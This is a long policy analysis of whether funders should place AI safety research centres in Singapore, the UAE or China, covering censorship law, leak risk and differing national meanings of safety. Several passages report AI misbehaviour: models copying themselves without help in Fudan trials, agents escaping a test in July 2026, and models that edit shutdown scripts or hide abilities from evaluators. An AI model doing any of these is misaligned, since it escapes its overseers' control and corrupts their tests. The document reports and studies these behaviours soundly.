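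Singapore's Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act of 2021 bears more directly on a funder placing safety capacity there as a hedge. The home affairs minister can act against online campaigns run for a foreign principal, and the government can designate people and groups as politically significant, who must then declare large donations and foreign ties. Appeals go to a tribunal, and the courts can review little beyond procedure. Officials said that ordinary academic collaboration was safe. A foreign-funded centre that tested models would face little risk, but one that campaigned for Singapore to license frontier developers would be using foreign money to try to change the law, which is close to what the act was written to prevent.

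Under the UAE's 2021 cybercrime law, anyone who publishes material online meant to damage the reputation of the state or its institutions can go to prison for up to five years. A prosecutor would have to stretch the wording to apply it to a technical paper, but researchers have to consider that possibility.

China regulates organisations as well as what they publish. Under the overseas NGO law, in force since 2017, a foreign charity must find an approved Chinese body to sponsor it before it can register with the police. Police may enter its offices, question its staff and examine its accounts. A charity without an office can run temporary activities through a Chinese partner that files them with the police. Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities or scientific research institutions fall under other rules, so a university laboratory has an easier way in than a grant-making foundation.

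Chinese authorities can also control when findings are published. In April 2020, two Chinese universities posted, and soon removed, notices saying that papers on the origin of Covid-19 needed clearance from a central government task force before submission to a journal. Virology had been an ordinary technical subject a few months earlier. Standing rules issued in 2021 forbid researchers from publishing a software flaw before the maker has a fix, apart from exceptional cases, and from sharing undisclosed flaws with foreigners other than the maker. It is unclear whether these rules cover tricks that defeat a chatbot's safeguards.

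That December the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software. One of the company's engineers had found the flaw and reported it first to the American foundation that maintains the software, which is standard practice among security researchers. A Chinese safety institute that warned London before Beijing about a dangerous model could expect a harsher penalty.

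### Has anyone published bad news about a national champion?

Researchers at a Chinese state university have published, in English, an alarming result about one of the country's leading AI companies. In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open models could make working copies of themselves on a computer without human help, which they described as crossing a red line. Alibaba's Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama in five, so the Chinese model came out worse than the American one. The test was easier than its description suggests, since the researchers gave the models the tools they needed and nobody was trying to stop them.

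The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk tests of July 2025 also covered Chinese models by name. It found that no model had crossed its red lines but placed most models in its middle zone for the ability to persuade people. The laboratory is state-backed and sells models, so it had reasons to avoid finding anything worse, but outsiders can check part of the work because the models are open.

In the UAE, the best evidence of research freedom comes from MBZUAI, whose developers published the weaknesses of their state-funded K2 models. Publishing bad results about G42 would be harder. In December 2019 the *New York Times* reported that ToTok, a popular Emirati messaging app with links to G42, was a government surveillance tool, which the app's makers denied. The evidence came from American officials and an American security researcher, and nobody living in the UAE could have published it safely.

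Singapore's government has submitted its own model for testing. The first red-teaming challenge, in late 2024, included SEA-LION, built by a publicly funded programme for South-East Asian languages, alongside models from Anthropic, Meta and the Canadian company Cohere. Participants looked for cultural stereotypes, a fairly safe subject. A more awkward fact emerged in January 2021, when a minister, answering an MP's question, told Parliament that police could obtain data from TraceTogether, a Covid app that the public had understood to be for contact tracing only. The government then passed a law limiting police use to serious crimes. The disclosure in Parliament is to Singapore's credit, but researchers had no comparable way to find this out. Singapore has no freedom-of-information law. In Britain, a charity called the Public Law Project used one to obtain the welfare department's own finding,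 made public in 2024, that a fraud-detection system treated some groups of claimants differently.

### Technical work, and Western interference

Defenders of these host states can reasonably say that most technical research there goes undisturbed. Nearly all the scholars in the cases above studied politics, labour or security, and the Fudan paper suggests that even alarming results about AI are acceptable when presented as engineering. A centre that tested open models in Thai or Arabic might work for twenty years without a ministry interfering.

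The Covid notices are the main reason for doubt. Officials left virologists alone until their subject became politically embarrassing, then took control of it within weeks. They could do the same to AI safety research just as quickly after a serious accident, or just before a national champion sells shares. Warnings are most useful at those moments, so a hedger who judges a host country by its ordinary years will overestimate how free its research is.

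Western governments also steer research, and the American one has lately done so crudely. The federal government froze or ended thousands of research grants in 2025. That March, *Wired* reported that new instructions to scientists working with the American AI safety institute had dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and asked for work to reduce "ideological bias". The American centre's published criticism has also followed the national interest. In September 2025 it released an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones. Scholars at Risk's *Free to Think 2026* (2026), a yearly record of attacks on universities, counted 382 attacks in 59 countries in the year to June 2026, according to Khaama Press' *Scholars at Risk Report Warns of Sharp Global Decline in Academic Freedom* (2026). It lists China for imprisoning scholars,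 and the United States for ideological funding cuts, partisan appointments to university boards and sweeping entry bans.

American researchers, however, could turn to the courts. Courts struck down a cap on the overhead costs that medical research grants cover, and the government had to reinstate most of the grant applications it had rejected. In the UAE, all judicial authority ultimately rests with the seven hereditary rulers, according to Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates*, and Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. Singapore's courts are competent and honest in commercial disputes, so a foreign centre could rely on them to enforce a contract, but they have rarely stopped the government on a political question.

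Pressure can also come from inside an institution. Scientific American's *See how academic freedom is changing around the world* charts a Nature Research Intelligence survey of more than 6,000 scientists. Those with more than 50 papers were the most likely to say their employer had no influence on the direction of their research, while those with ten or fewer most often reported a moderate influence. A new centre abroad would probably hire mostly junior people, who would find it hardest to resist a nervous director.

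Singapore's restrictions apply mainly to advocacy, criticism of the government and some appointments. If these ruled out a quarter of what a centre wanted to do, its usable share would be 0.75, above the two-thirds break-even in the earlier example. In the UAE, the share depends on the subject. It might be nearly as high for a group studying MBZUAI's open models or the safety of Arabic systems, and close to zero for one examining how the state itself uses AI.

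A funder can raise these shares a little by keeping copies of all data abroad and publishing sensitive findings jointly with an institute in, say, Tokyo, so that local staff are not solely responsible for them. These steps protect results better than they protect people, especially citizens of the host state. Salma al-Shehab, a Saudi doctoral student at the University of Leeds, posted support for jailed women's rights activists on Twitter while living in England. The Saudi authorities arrested her in January 2021, when she went home on holiday, and a court later sentenced her to 34 years in prison. Judges cut the sentence on appeal, and she was released in February 2025.

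## What could leak or be turned to other uses?

Keeping copies of a centre's data abroad protects its findings from censorship, but each copy makes theft more likely. This does not matter for most safety research, because the researchers mean to publish it anyway. A smaller part of the research would help an attacker, a rival developer or the host government's own security services.

### What makes safety work sensitive

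Testers find out whether a model could help someone carry out a cyber-attack or make a biological weapon by trying to get the most harmful help they can from it and recording the results. Their notes show which models are most useful for these purposes and which safeguards fail. The test questions can be sensitive too, because specialists may write them using knowledge that governments restrict. A hostile developer could also use the tests to measure its own progress.

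Testers rely on elicitation, techniques for getting a model's best performance, because a careless test can make a dangerous model look safe. The same techniques can make the model better at other tasks. For example, telling language models to think step by step raised their scores on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products.

Testers may also have pre-release access, sometimes to a version without the usual safeguards, which makes their accounts worth stealing. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model permanently. The system under test can also escape, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, so a centre that tests agents could damage its host's networks even without a theft.

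### What rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* describes four risks of joint research. Such research might advance the most capable AI everywhere, or help a rival catch up with the leader. It might reveal secrets about something other than AI, as when a study of AI-enabled hacking needs details of a country's networks. It might give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by misusing shared computers.

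The paper rates four research areas against these risks. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as those for reporting accidents. Infrastructure covers shared software and computers, and evaluations are tests of what models can do.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
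|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are safest because they mostly contain what all sides already know. Verification is nearly as safe because the parties can limit each check to facts they have agreed to reveal. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let states fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

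The ratings are expert judgements, and the paper leaves assessing the benefits of each area to later work. Two of its writers work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, so they have a reason to rate some areas as safe for cooperation. The ratings also concern temporary joint projects. A permanent centre exposes its work for longer, although Singapore and the Gulf states are not the West's rivals in the way China is.

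### Three levels of sensitivity

A hedger can use these ratings to sort safety functions by where they can go.

Any country can host open work, including published research, standards and meetings such as those behind the Singapore Consensus. Much of this work already crosses the sharpest political divide, as China has been American safety researchers' largest source of foreign co-authors since 2017. Verification research can also be done anywhere, as long as it doesn't need the inner details of a company's chips.

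Conditional work includes shared test methods and joint exercises. General testing software, such as Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, carries little risk, and so do tests for bias or for failures in Thai or Arabic. Tests of hacking or biological knowledge carry more risk. Partners can share the software but not the dangerous questions, or run a test in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer where neither side sees the other's material. Before the exercise begins, they should agree on who may see the results.

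As few people as possible should have access to restricted work, wherever they are. Restricted work includes the weights of closed models, unpublished results about dangerous abilities, and the methods that produced those results. The paper doesn't rate holding weights as an area of cooperation, but it says that a developer's particular security measures must stay confidential and that only general standards for protecting weights are fit to share.

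### China's intelligence law

Article 7 of China's *National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires any organisation or citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep its secrets.

Readers disagree about how much that adds. CCAS's *China-National Intelligence Law* compares the final text with the draft of six weeks earlier and finds that the drafters softened some duties and became less explicit about whom they bind, but that the wording still puts serious obligations on foreigners' Chinese partners and co-workers in particular. NCSC (2023), a warning to companies from the American government's counterintelligence centre, claims only that Chinese laws "may" compel the local Chinese staff of American firms to help. Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* gives a narrow reading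 of another article, under which only terrorists, spies and dissidents need worry, but contrasts it with the December 2017 regulations for a related counter-espionage law, which extend to "fabricating or distorting facts". A researcher who published an alarming result about a Chinese model might be at risk if the police preferred the broader reading.

In 2018, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei gave American regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that Chinese law does not let the state order a manufacturer to install backdoors. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the state can get a company's help whatever the statute says. Clarke's point matters more to anyone placing safety capacity in China as a hedge, because a researcher who refused a request would have to argue the case in courts that answer to the Communist Party.

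It is safest to assume that the Chinese state can obtain anything a centre's staff in China know. This is not a problem for open work, but it rules out restricted work and limits joint exercises to subjects on which both sides could publish the results.

The law applies to citizens as well as organisations, so it may also cover Chinese researchers in Singapore. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty applies abroad, though officials can put pressure on relatives at home. Barring Chinese nationals would exclude many of the people a Singapore centre is meant to bring together, and would not prevent leaks by anyone else. Limiting each person's access to what their own task requires would give better protection and exclude fewer people.

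### The conditions on G42

American concern about the UAE has centred on G42. In late 2023 the *New York Times* reported on the company's ties to Huawei and other Chinese companies. Lim (2024), in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*, reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said weeks later that it could not work with both sides. G42 had held stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok. South China Morning Post's *Microsoft invests US$1.5 billion in UAE's G42 in pivot from China* (2024) describes an unusual deal in which G42 promised the American government that it would divest from China.

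Microsoft then bought a minority stake for $1.5 billion and put its president, Brad Smith, on G42's board. Microsoft (2024) described a binding agreement that commits both companies to American and international rules on trade, security and responsible AI. The deal also protected the AI products that Microsoft shares with G42 and required G42 to stop using Huawei's telecoms equipment, according to the *New York Times* account relayed by ThePrint. The American and Emirati governments advised on the agreement but are not parties to it, so Microsoft polices a partner in which it has invested.

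A 2026 *Wall Street Journal* investigation described how Washington checked G42's promises. According to NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*, the CIA sent a senior officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to judge whether G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun, could be trusted with advanced chips. When American intelligence contradicted the company's assurances, Gannon hinted at the problem so that the Emiratis could fix it. NEWSru.co.il's *WSJ*, a Russian-language summary of the same investigation, adds that G42 later said it had removed about $150 million of Huawei equipment and opened its data centres and staff to American checks. Critics in the Biden administration thought that Gannon had grown too close to the Emiratis and had helped Washington overlook G42's remaining links with China. A company that learns which breaches its inspectors have noticed can fix only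 those, so a good record afterwards is weaker evidence of compliance than it looks.

Dent (2026), in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, argues that outsiders still need to verify G42's ownership, partnerships and operations independently, and that Saudi Arabia poses a similar problem because it works with both American and Chinese technology companies. According to Yeni Şafak's *US intelligence warns China could access F-35 tech via Saudi Arabia*, the Pentagon's intelligence agency warned that China could obtain secrets of the F-35 fighter jet through Saudi Arabia's telecoms networks, which rely heavily on Chinese equipment.

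All these conditions protect American technology from China, but none protects a safety centre's work from the Emirati state. Peng Xiao once worked for a company owned by DarkMatter, an Emirati cyber-security firm that hired former spies. In 2021 three former members of American intelligence agencies and the armed forces agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle US charges over hacking services they had provided to an Emirati company. They had learned their skills in American service and took them to a better-paid job. A specialist who tests models for hacking ability could do the same. Sorting work into levels is therefore not enough, because a centre in Abu Dhabi that did only open research would still employ people who remembered restricted results from their last post.

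### The chip cases in Singapore

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men over servers that may have held Nvidia chips. Police had arrested them and six others after an anonymous tip-off. The home affairs minister said Singapore had acted without any foreign request and did not know for certain whether the servers had gone further than Malaysia, according to CNA's *2 men charged with fraud over alleged movement of Nvidia chips*. Prosecutors allege defendants misled Dell, Super Micro and Asus about who would use the servers.

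Prosecutors in Singapore's Nvidia chips case charged a fourth person in April 2026, four companies in July and a fifth person, who faces 41 charges, on 12 November, according to The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*. Those 41 charges concern 917 servers worth more than US$100 million, which two further companies allegedly bought despite having grounds to suspect a crime. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that the newest defendants are due back in court on 4 January 2027. One group's former chief executive and three of its companies said they would contest all the charges, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*.

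Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) explains that the main charges are for fraud because Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. If someone at a Singapore centre passed on test results in breach of an American rule, the police could act only if Singaporean law also forbade it. A hedger would therefore have to write the restrictions into contracts, which Singapore's courts enforce reliably.

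Singapore is also investigating Megaspeed, a local cloud company that American authorities suspect of helping China get access to Nvidia chips. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* reports that American and Singaporean officials inspected the company together in June 2025 and that the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation.

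In both cases, chips passed through Singapore, and its police cooperated or acted unprompted. The cases are weak evidence of whether a research centre there would keep its secrets, because a trader who resells servers has different motives and opportunities from a scientist.

The suspicion has nevertheless made it harder to work in Singapore. The American rule of November 2026 on renting out computing power also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the reason, "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and notes an exemption for companies with American headquarters that meet reporting requirements. An independent Singaporean institute would now need a US licence to stockpile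 advanced chips for open-model research. An American company's branch might not, although it would be a weaker hedge than an independent institute.

### Leaks in the West

*Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*, in The Standard, reports that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, including a co-founder, with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of AI technology to China, about 25 times the value of the servers in the latest Singapore charges. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, from WSVN, reports that Huang resigned in November after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom some American officials suspect of informing for Beijing. China denies the allegation, and Nvidia has found no reason to believe its secrets were compromised.

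The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model is a closer parallel to safety work. Meta gave the model's weights to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted the files on a public forum. One careless or ill-disposed recipient was enough to cause the leak, without a spy or hostile government.

Western governments can also demand a company's help in secret. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets ministers, with a judge's approval, order a company to keep its systems open to interception. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud backups from British users in February 2025, after reports of such an order. The need for a judge's approval is a real difference from China, but a centre in London cannot promise its partners complete secrecy either.

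Each additional holder of a secret makes a leak more likely, wherever that holder is. If each holder has a 5% chance of leaking it over ten years, independently of the others, the chance of a leak with four holders is about 19%. Although a backup needs only one surviving copy, a secret stays safe only if every holder keeps it. For restricted work, a second location, even one in Amsterdam, therefore adds to the risk of misuse that the earlier calculation subtracted from a backup's value.

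### Does the hedge cover the wrong work?

If only open work can safely be placed in any country, a hedge in Singapore or the Gulf may protect the functions that a political shock threatens least. Published papers have already been copied so widely that no government could withdraw them.

The recent shocks only partly fit this argument. Washington and London both kept their most sensitive tests, while open work suffered, including the American centre's public reports and Britain's research on bias. Defence and intelligence services want the sensitive tests whoever is in office, but open research has less support in government. Published papers remain available after a shock, but the people writing the next ones may lose their salaries, which a centre abroad can pay.

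However, many countries can do that, including democracies with freer universities than any of the candidates. Singapore has a clear advantage only in hosting meetings between Chinese and American researchers.

The argument holds better for pre-release access, which Britain partly lost in September 2026. The June restriction would also have cut off a second centre in any foreign country.

In the earlier invented example, the non-democratic backup survived 61% of losses at home and the democratic one 40%. Suppose the non-democratic backup can hold no restricted work, the democratic one can hold all of it, and both can do everything else. The non-democratic backup is then the better choice only if restricted work makes up less than about a third of the capacity's value. If the democracy could hold only half of the restricted work, as Britain's experience suggests, the threshold rises to about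 half. For a funder who mainly wants to keep researchers employed and in contact with one another, restricted work's share of the value is well below both thresholds. For one who wants early warning about unreleased American models, the share is above both. That funder would gain more from a developer's binding promise of access than from a second office.

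## Do these governments mean the same thing by AI safety?

Researchers in Beijing and London can run the same test on the same model and disagree about whether it passed. For example, a chatbot that declines to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings satisfies a Chinese regulator, but a Western tester may record the refusal as censorship. Anyone who places safety work abroad as a hedge needs to know how much of that work depends on judgments like these.

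### Anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. It appears in the Chinese terms for food safety and cybersecurity, and in the name of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian spy agency. In English, as Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains, safety usually means preventing harm in general, while security implies an adversary. German also has one word for both, *Sicherheit*. Because *anquan* has both meanings, a single Chinese policy can cover faulty models, hackers and political critics.

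Translation hides some of the differences in meaning. The English text of China's first AI safety framework, in AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), uses "safety" in its title and "security" in its principles. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, warn that *anquan*, the Chinese word for both, can mean anything from the extreme risks that worry Western researchers to the control of politically sensitive content.

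The latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), comes from TC260, a standards committee under China's cyberspace regulator. The framework's list of risks includes models that refuse to shut down, hide their abilities from evaluators or break out of a test to attack real systems, which testers in London also look for. But the list also includes illegal output and foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips and software, which few Western researchers would call AI safety problems. The framework also criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their safeguards. That is a fair technical point, and it suits China, whose companies mostly publish their models' weights.

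The framework is only guidance. Sheehan and Singer find that control over political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. They expect this to continue, although they see the growing attention to weapons and loss of control as a real change.

### The Chinese content rules

China's main binding text is a set of interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to "uphold the core socialist values", twelve official virtues that include patriotism and harmony. Yang, in *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore's Position in International Ethical Fragmentation*, notes that the article also bans output that incites people to overturn the socialist system, and argues that other countries cannot adopt a moral framework that starts from the legitimacy of the Communist Party.

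In February 2024 TC260 published a document telling companies how to show that they comply. It lists 31 risks, eight of which concern violations of the core socialist values. A company must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those that testers draw from it. A second bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a company can't pass by making its model silent on anything to do with China. In the same document, TC260 tells developers to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, but it sets no pass mark for that.

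The 2023 measures don't apply to research institutions that offer no AI service to the Chinese public. A laboratory in Shanghai can therefore study an uncensored model, though other laws still limit what it may publish about the results.

Critics consider the whole Chinese approach compromised. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls key parts of it "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Open Forum's *'AI safety' also means protection from authoritarian abuse* argues that the government puts the regime's security above human wellbeing. The content rules support this criticism, but it applies less well to the framework's pages on runaway agents, which describe dangers to everyone.

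### What the other governments count

The table compares the five governments' approaches to three kinds of risk.

| Government | Weapons and hacking | Loss of human control | Content and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Guidance | Guidance, with a mandatory standard for agents in preparation | Binding rules, with tests before release |
| Singapore | Research priority, but no published tests by its institute | Research priority, and part of its case for a UN convention | Tests for stereotypes and privacy; ministers can order corrections |
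| UAE | Mostly left to companies such as G42 | Filters for agents in development | Product checks against national policy |
| Britain | Tests by its institute | Tests by its institute | No longer part of the institute's work |
| United States | Tests by its centre | Guidance on agents | Tests of Chinese models for party narratives; neutrality rules for federal purchases |

Singapore's conception of AI safety is the closest to that of most Western safety researchers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute gives loss-of-control assessment its own part in the 2026 Consensus. Yang doubts that technical research can stay out of politics, because someone has to decide what counts as a "risk" before anyone can measure it. Singapore's definition of risk puts unusual weight on harmony among races and religions, which explains why its first public test of chatbots looked for cultural stereotypes.

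The Gulf governments say less about what a model must not output, but they do set limits. In September 2025 the UAE's media authorities warned people not to use AI to depict national symbols or public figures without permission. Saudi Arabia's Humain advertises its chatbot as fluent in Islamic values as well as Arabic. The independent reviews that Faisal Al Bannai wants would still need someone to decide what counts as harm.

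Western definitions have moved too. In 2025 Britain's institute dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work, and the American centre began promoting its own country's AI industry. That July President Trump signed an order on "woke AI" that told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A company can ignore this order and still sell to the public, which it can't do under the Chinese rules, but the order makes a model's politics a government concern in Washington as well.

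Acceptable use is just as unsettled at home. In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic because the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. A centre founded abroad in 2024 to follow the UK's idea of safety would now be preserving some work the UK has since dropped, such as research on bias. A funder who thinks the UK's earlier idea was right would count this as a success for the hedge.

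### The Chinese response to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development of the most capable models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. The essay also urged tighter curbs on Chinese developers to keep America ahead, according to the Straits Times article *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*.

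Two days later an editorial in the state newspaper *China Daily* called the proposal a "coordinated play". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes its claim that the proposal was meant to hold back Chinese AI, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) pointed out that the companies calling for a slowdown were still buying computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares.

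The charge has some basis, since Amodei openly wanted to preserve the American lead. But a self-interested warning can still be correct, and the editorial did not deny the danger. It said the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone". On the same day, TC260 published Framework 3.0, whose preface warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and that people may fail to foresee or control the result, the same reason Amodei had given for slowing down. The foreign ministry also changed its emphasis. Its spokesman complained of "fearmongering" on the Monday, and on the Tuesday called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported.

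An essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, that appeared on 13 September was probably not one of these replies, although some commentators read it alongside them. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) found no mention of the slowdown calls in the essay and no sign that its timing was deliberate.

Chen's first concern was that hostile forces would use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours and set people against one another. He called this a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security", according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He then listed AI-assisted hacking, foreign spies' use of AI to collect data, foreign restrictions on technology, laws that lag behind, and warfare. Thorbecke notes in *AI armageddon looks different from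 China* that Chen did not mention human extinction. His proposals included a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings, faster legislation, and more research on chips and software.

Chen runs a spy agency, so one would expect him to put subversion and espionage first. His essay still matters for a hedge, because his ministry would have a say in what a foreign-backed centre could do. In Cowhig's (2026) English translation of the essay, Chen calls innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". The word translated as "security" is again *anquan*.

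### Experts who see agreement

In CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Brian Tse of Concordia AI said that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them. In Gulf News' *AI agents acting without oversight 'would rank very high'*, he said that Chinese policy concentrates on present-day harms and treats AI as a technology like electricity or the car, useful and manageable through regulation. Kevin Xu, who runs an American technology fund, also saw more similarities than differences, and said that Chinese disputes over AI safety don't "go viral in public".

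Tse has a reason to stress agreement, because his organisation depends on the two sides having something to discuss. Scientists can also agree on a list of dangers while their governments spend money on different ones. In a commentary that China Daily quoted, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory combined national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival in a single aim. This shows how easily the Chinese concept of AI safety can cover both national concerns and human survival, but not which would take priority if they conflicted.

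Agreement is easiest to see when nobody's politics are at stake. In September, Calif, a security company in California, showed that it could use AI to build a worm that took over accounts on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app. Thorbecke reports that Calif told the app's owner, Tencent, which quickly fixed the flaws. Both companies wanted the accounts secure, so they did not have to settle what safety means.

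### Do models carry their makers' politics?

Experiments can measure some of these differences. Maarten Buyl and colleagues at Ghent University asked nearly twenty language models to describe about 4,000 political figures, then asked each model how favourable its description had been. This avoids asking for an opinion outright, which models often decline to give. The same model rated people differently in Chinese and English, and critics of Beijing, such as the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, were rated more favourably in English. Western models also differed from one another, for example on social inequality. The method measures how favourable the descriptions are, not how accurate, and it relies on models to rate their own descriptions.

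To test for censorship, Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models, repeating each 100 times because answers vary from run to run. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers and made more errors. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The gap between Chinese and American models was larger than the gap between questions in Chinese and in English, which suggests that developers' deliberate choices matter more than the language of the training text. But the questions covered only China, and other models might have done poorly on questions about American politics.

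The American government's AI safety centre has run similar tests. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. It later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively lightly in English, Spanish and Arabic. A tester who worked only in English would have missed most of this censorship, so a centre in Singapore with staff who speak Chinese and English would be well placed to repeat the work.

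The results broadly agree with Pan and Xu's, which makes them more credible, but the centre is an interested party and decided which narratives counted as misleading. It also has no programme to test American models for American narratives. An institute in Seoul or Singapore might run both kinds of test with less of a stake in the results.

Gulf models have received much less attention. MBZUAI's test of its latest model, described earlier, rewarded refusals of requests that are harmful in an Emirati context, which shows that its developers also include local judgments in their idea of safety. Nobody seems to have tested the K2, Falcon and Fanar models on a large set of questions about the Gulf's rulers, migrant workers or political prisoners. The K2 models are public, so a researcher anywhere could test them cheaply, and a funder considering Abu Dhabi should pay for that test first.

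Politics can also affect how well a model does technical work. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of ordinary cases, and in 27.2% when the request mentioned that the program was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental effect of training the model to follow Chinese rules. The company sells security products and tested an early version of the model, so others should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

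### Which work carries over

Methods for detecting dangerous behaviour mostly carry over unchanged from one government to another. A tester can check whether a model resists being turned off by giving it a task, sending a shutdown command and seeing whether it has edited the shutdown script. The tester can check whether it hides its abilities by comparing its scores when it seems to know it is being tested with its scores when it doesn't. The tester's politics don't change either result, and Framework 3.0 describes both behaviours in terms that a British researcher could use.

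Judgments about content transfer poorly between governments. A model that refuses 95% of political questions passes under the Chinese rules but fails in Pan and Xu's study. Governments also disagree about surveillance. China's national AI plan, as Cowhig summarises it, promotes using AI in law enforcement and public safety, while the European Union bans some of these uses, such as social scoring. A report from Beijing that a police system is "safe" might mean only that it is accurate and hard to hack.

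Research on deception falls between these two categories. A model that claims to know nothing about Tiananmen, although its training data covered it, is hiding what it knows. This makes censored models useful for testing lie detectors, but a laboratory in Beijing could hardly publish the best examples. Research on control is similar, because techniques that make a model reliably refuse to help develop a pathogen can also make it reliably refuse to criticise a government. Exporting these techniques therefore helps censors as well as safety researchers.

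A centre's usable capacity therefore depends partly on how much of its work involves such judgments. Suppose people at home can use all of its value-free work and a quarter of the rest. If 80% of the centre's effort goes to value-free work, its usable share is 0.85 (0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2). At 30%, the share falls to about 0.48. The non-democratic backup in the earlier example needed a usable share of two thirds, which requires a little over half of the work to be value-free.

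This reduction partly overlaps with the one for state control, because the subjects a government restricts are often those on which its values differ. For Singapore, the earlier guess of 0.75 would fall to about 0.64 if the two reductions were separate and stay at 0.75 if they were identical. Singapore's value differences with the West are smaller than China's, so the true figure is probably nearer 0.75. A funder could protect more of the share by having the centre publish its raw model outputs along with its verdicts, so that readers who define harm differently can rescore them.

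## Is it legitimate to build safety capacity with undemocratic governments?

Publishing raw outputs lets readers correct for a host government's values, but it doesn't settle whether to work with that government. Abu Dhabi's rulers are unelected, so a charity that opens a foreign safety centre there has to decide how far their permission justifies the project. Philosophers treat this as a question of legitimacy, which is roughly the right to govern. They usually base it on the consent of the people affected or on good results that those people share fairly.

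### Consent and results

John Locke wrote in 1689 that nobody can come under political power without agreeing to it, and he counted living in a country as tacit agreement. David Hume answered in 1748 that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority because he does not jump into the sea. Most democratic theorists since have looked for consent in elections, open debate and the power to remove a government. On another view, legitimacy depends on results, meaning whether a government protects people's basic interests and spreads benefits and burdens fairly. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called these "input" legitimacy, or government by the people, and "output" legitimacy, or government for the people. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also separates procedures from outcomes and argues that a democratic theory of AI governance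 needs both.

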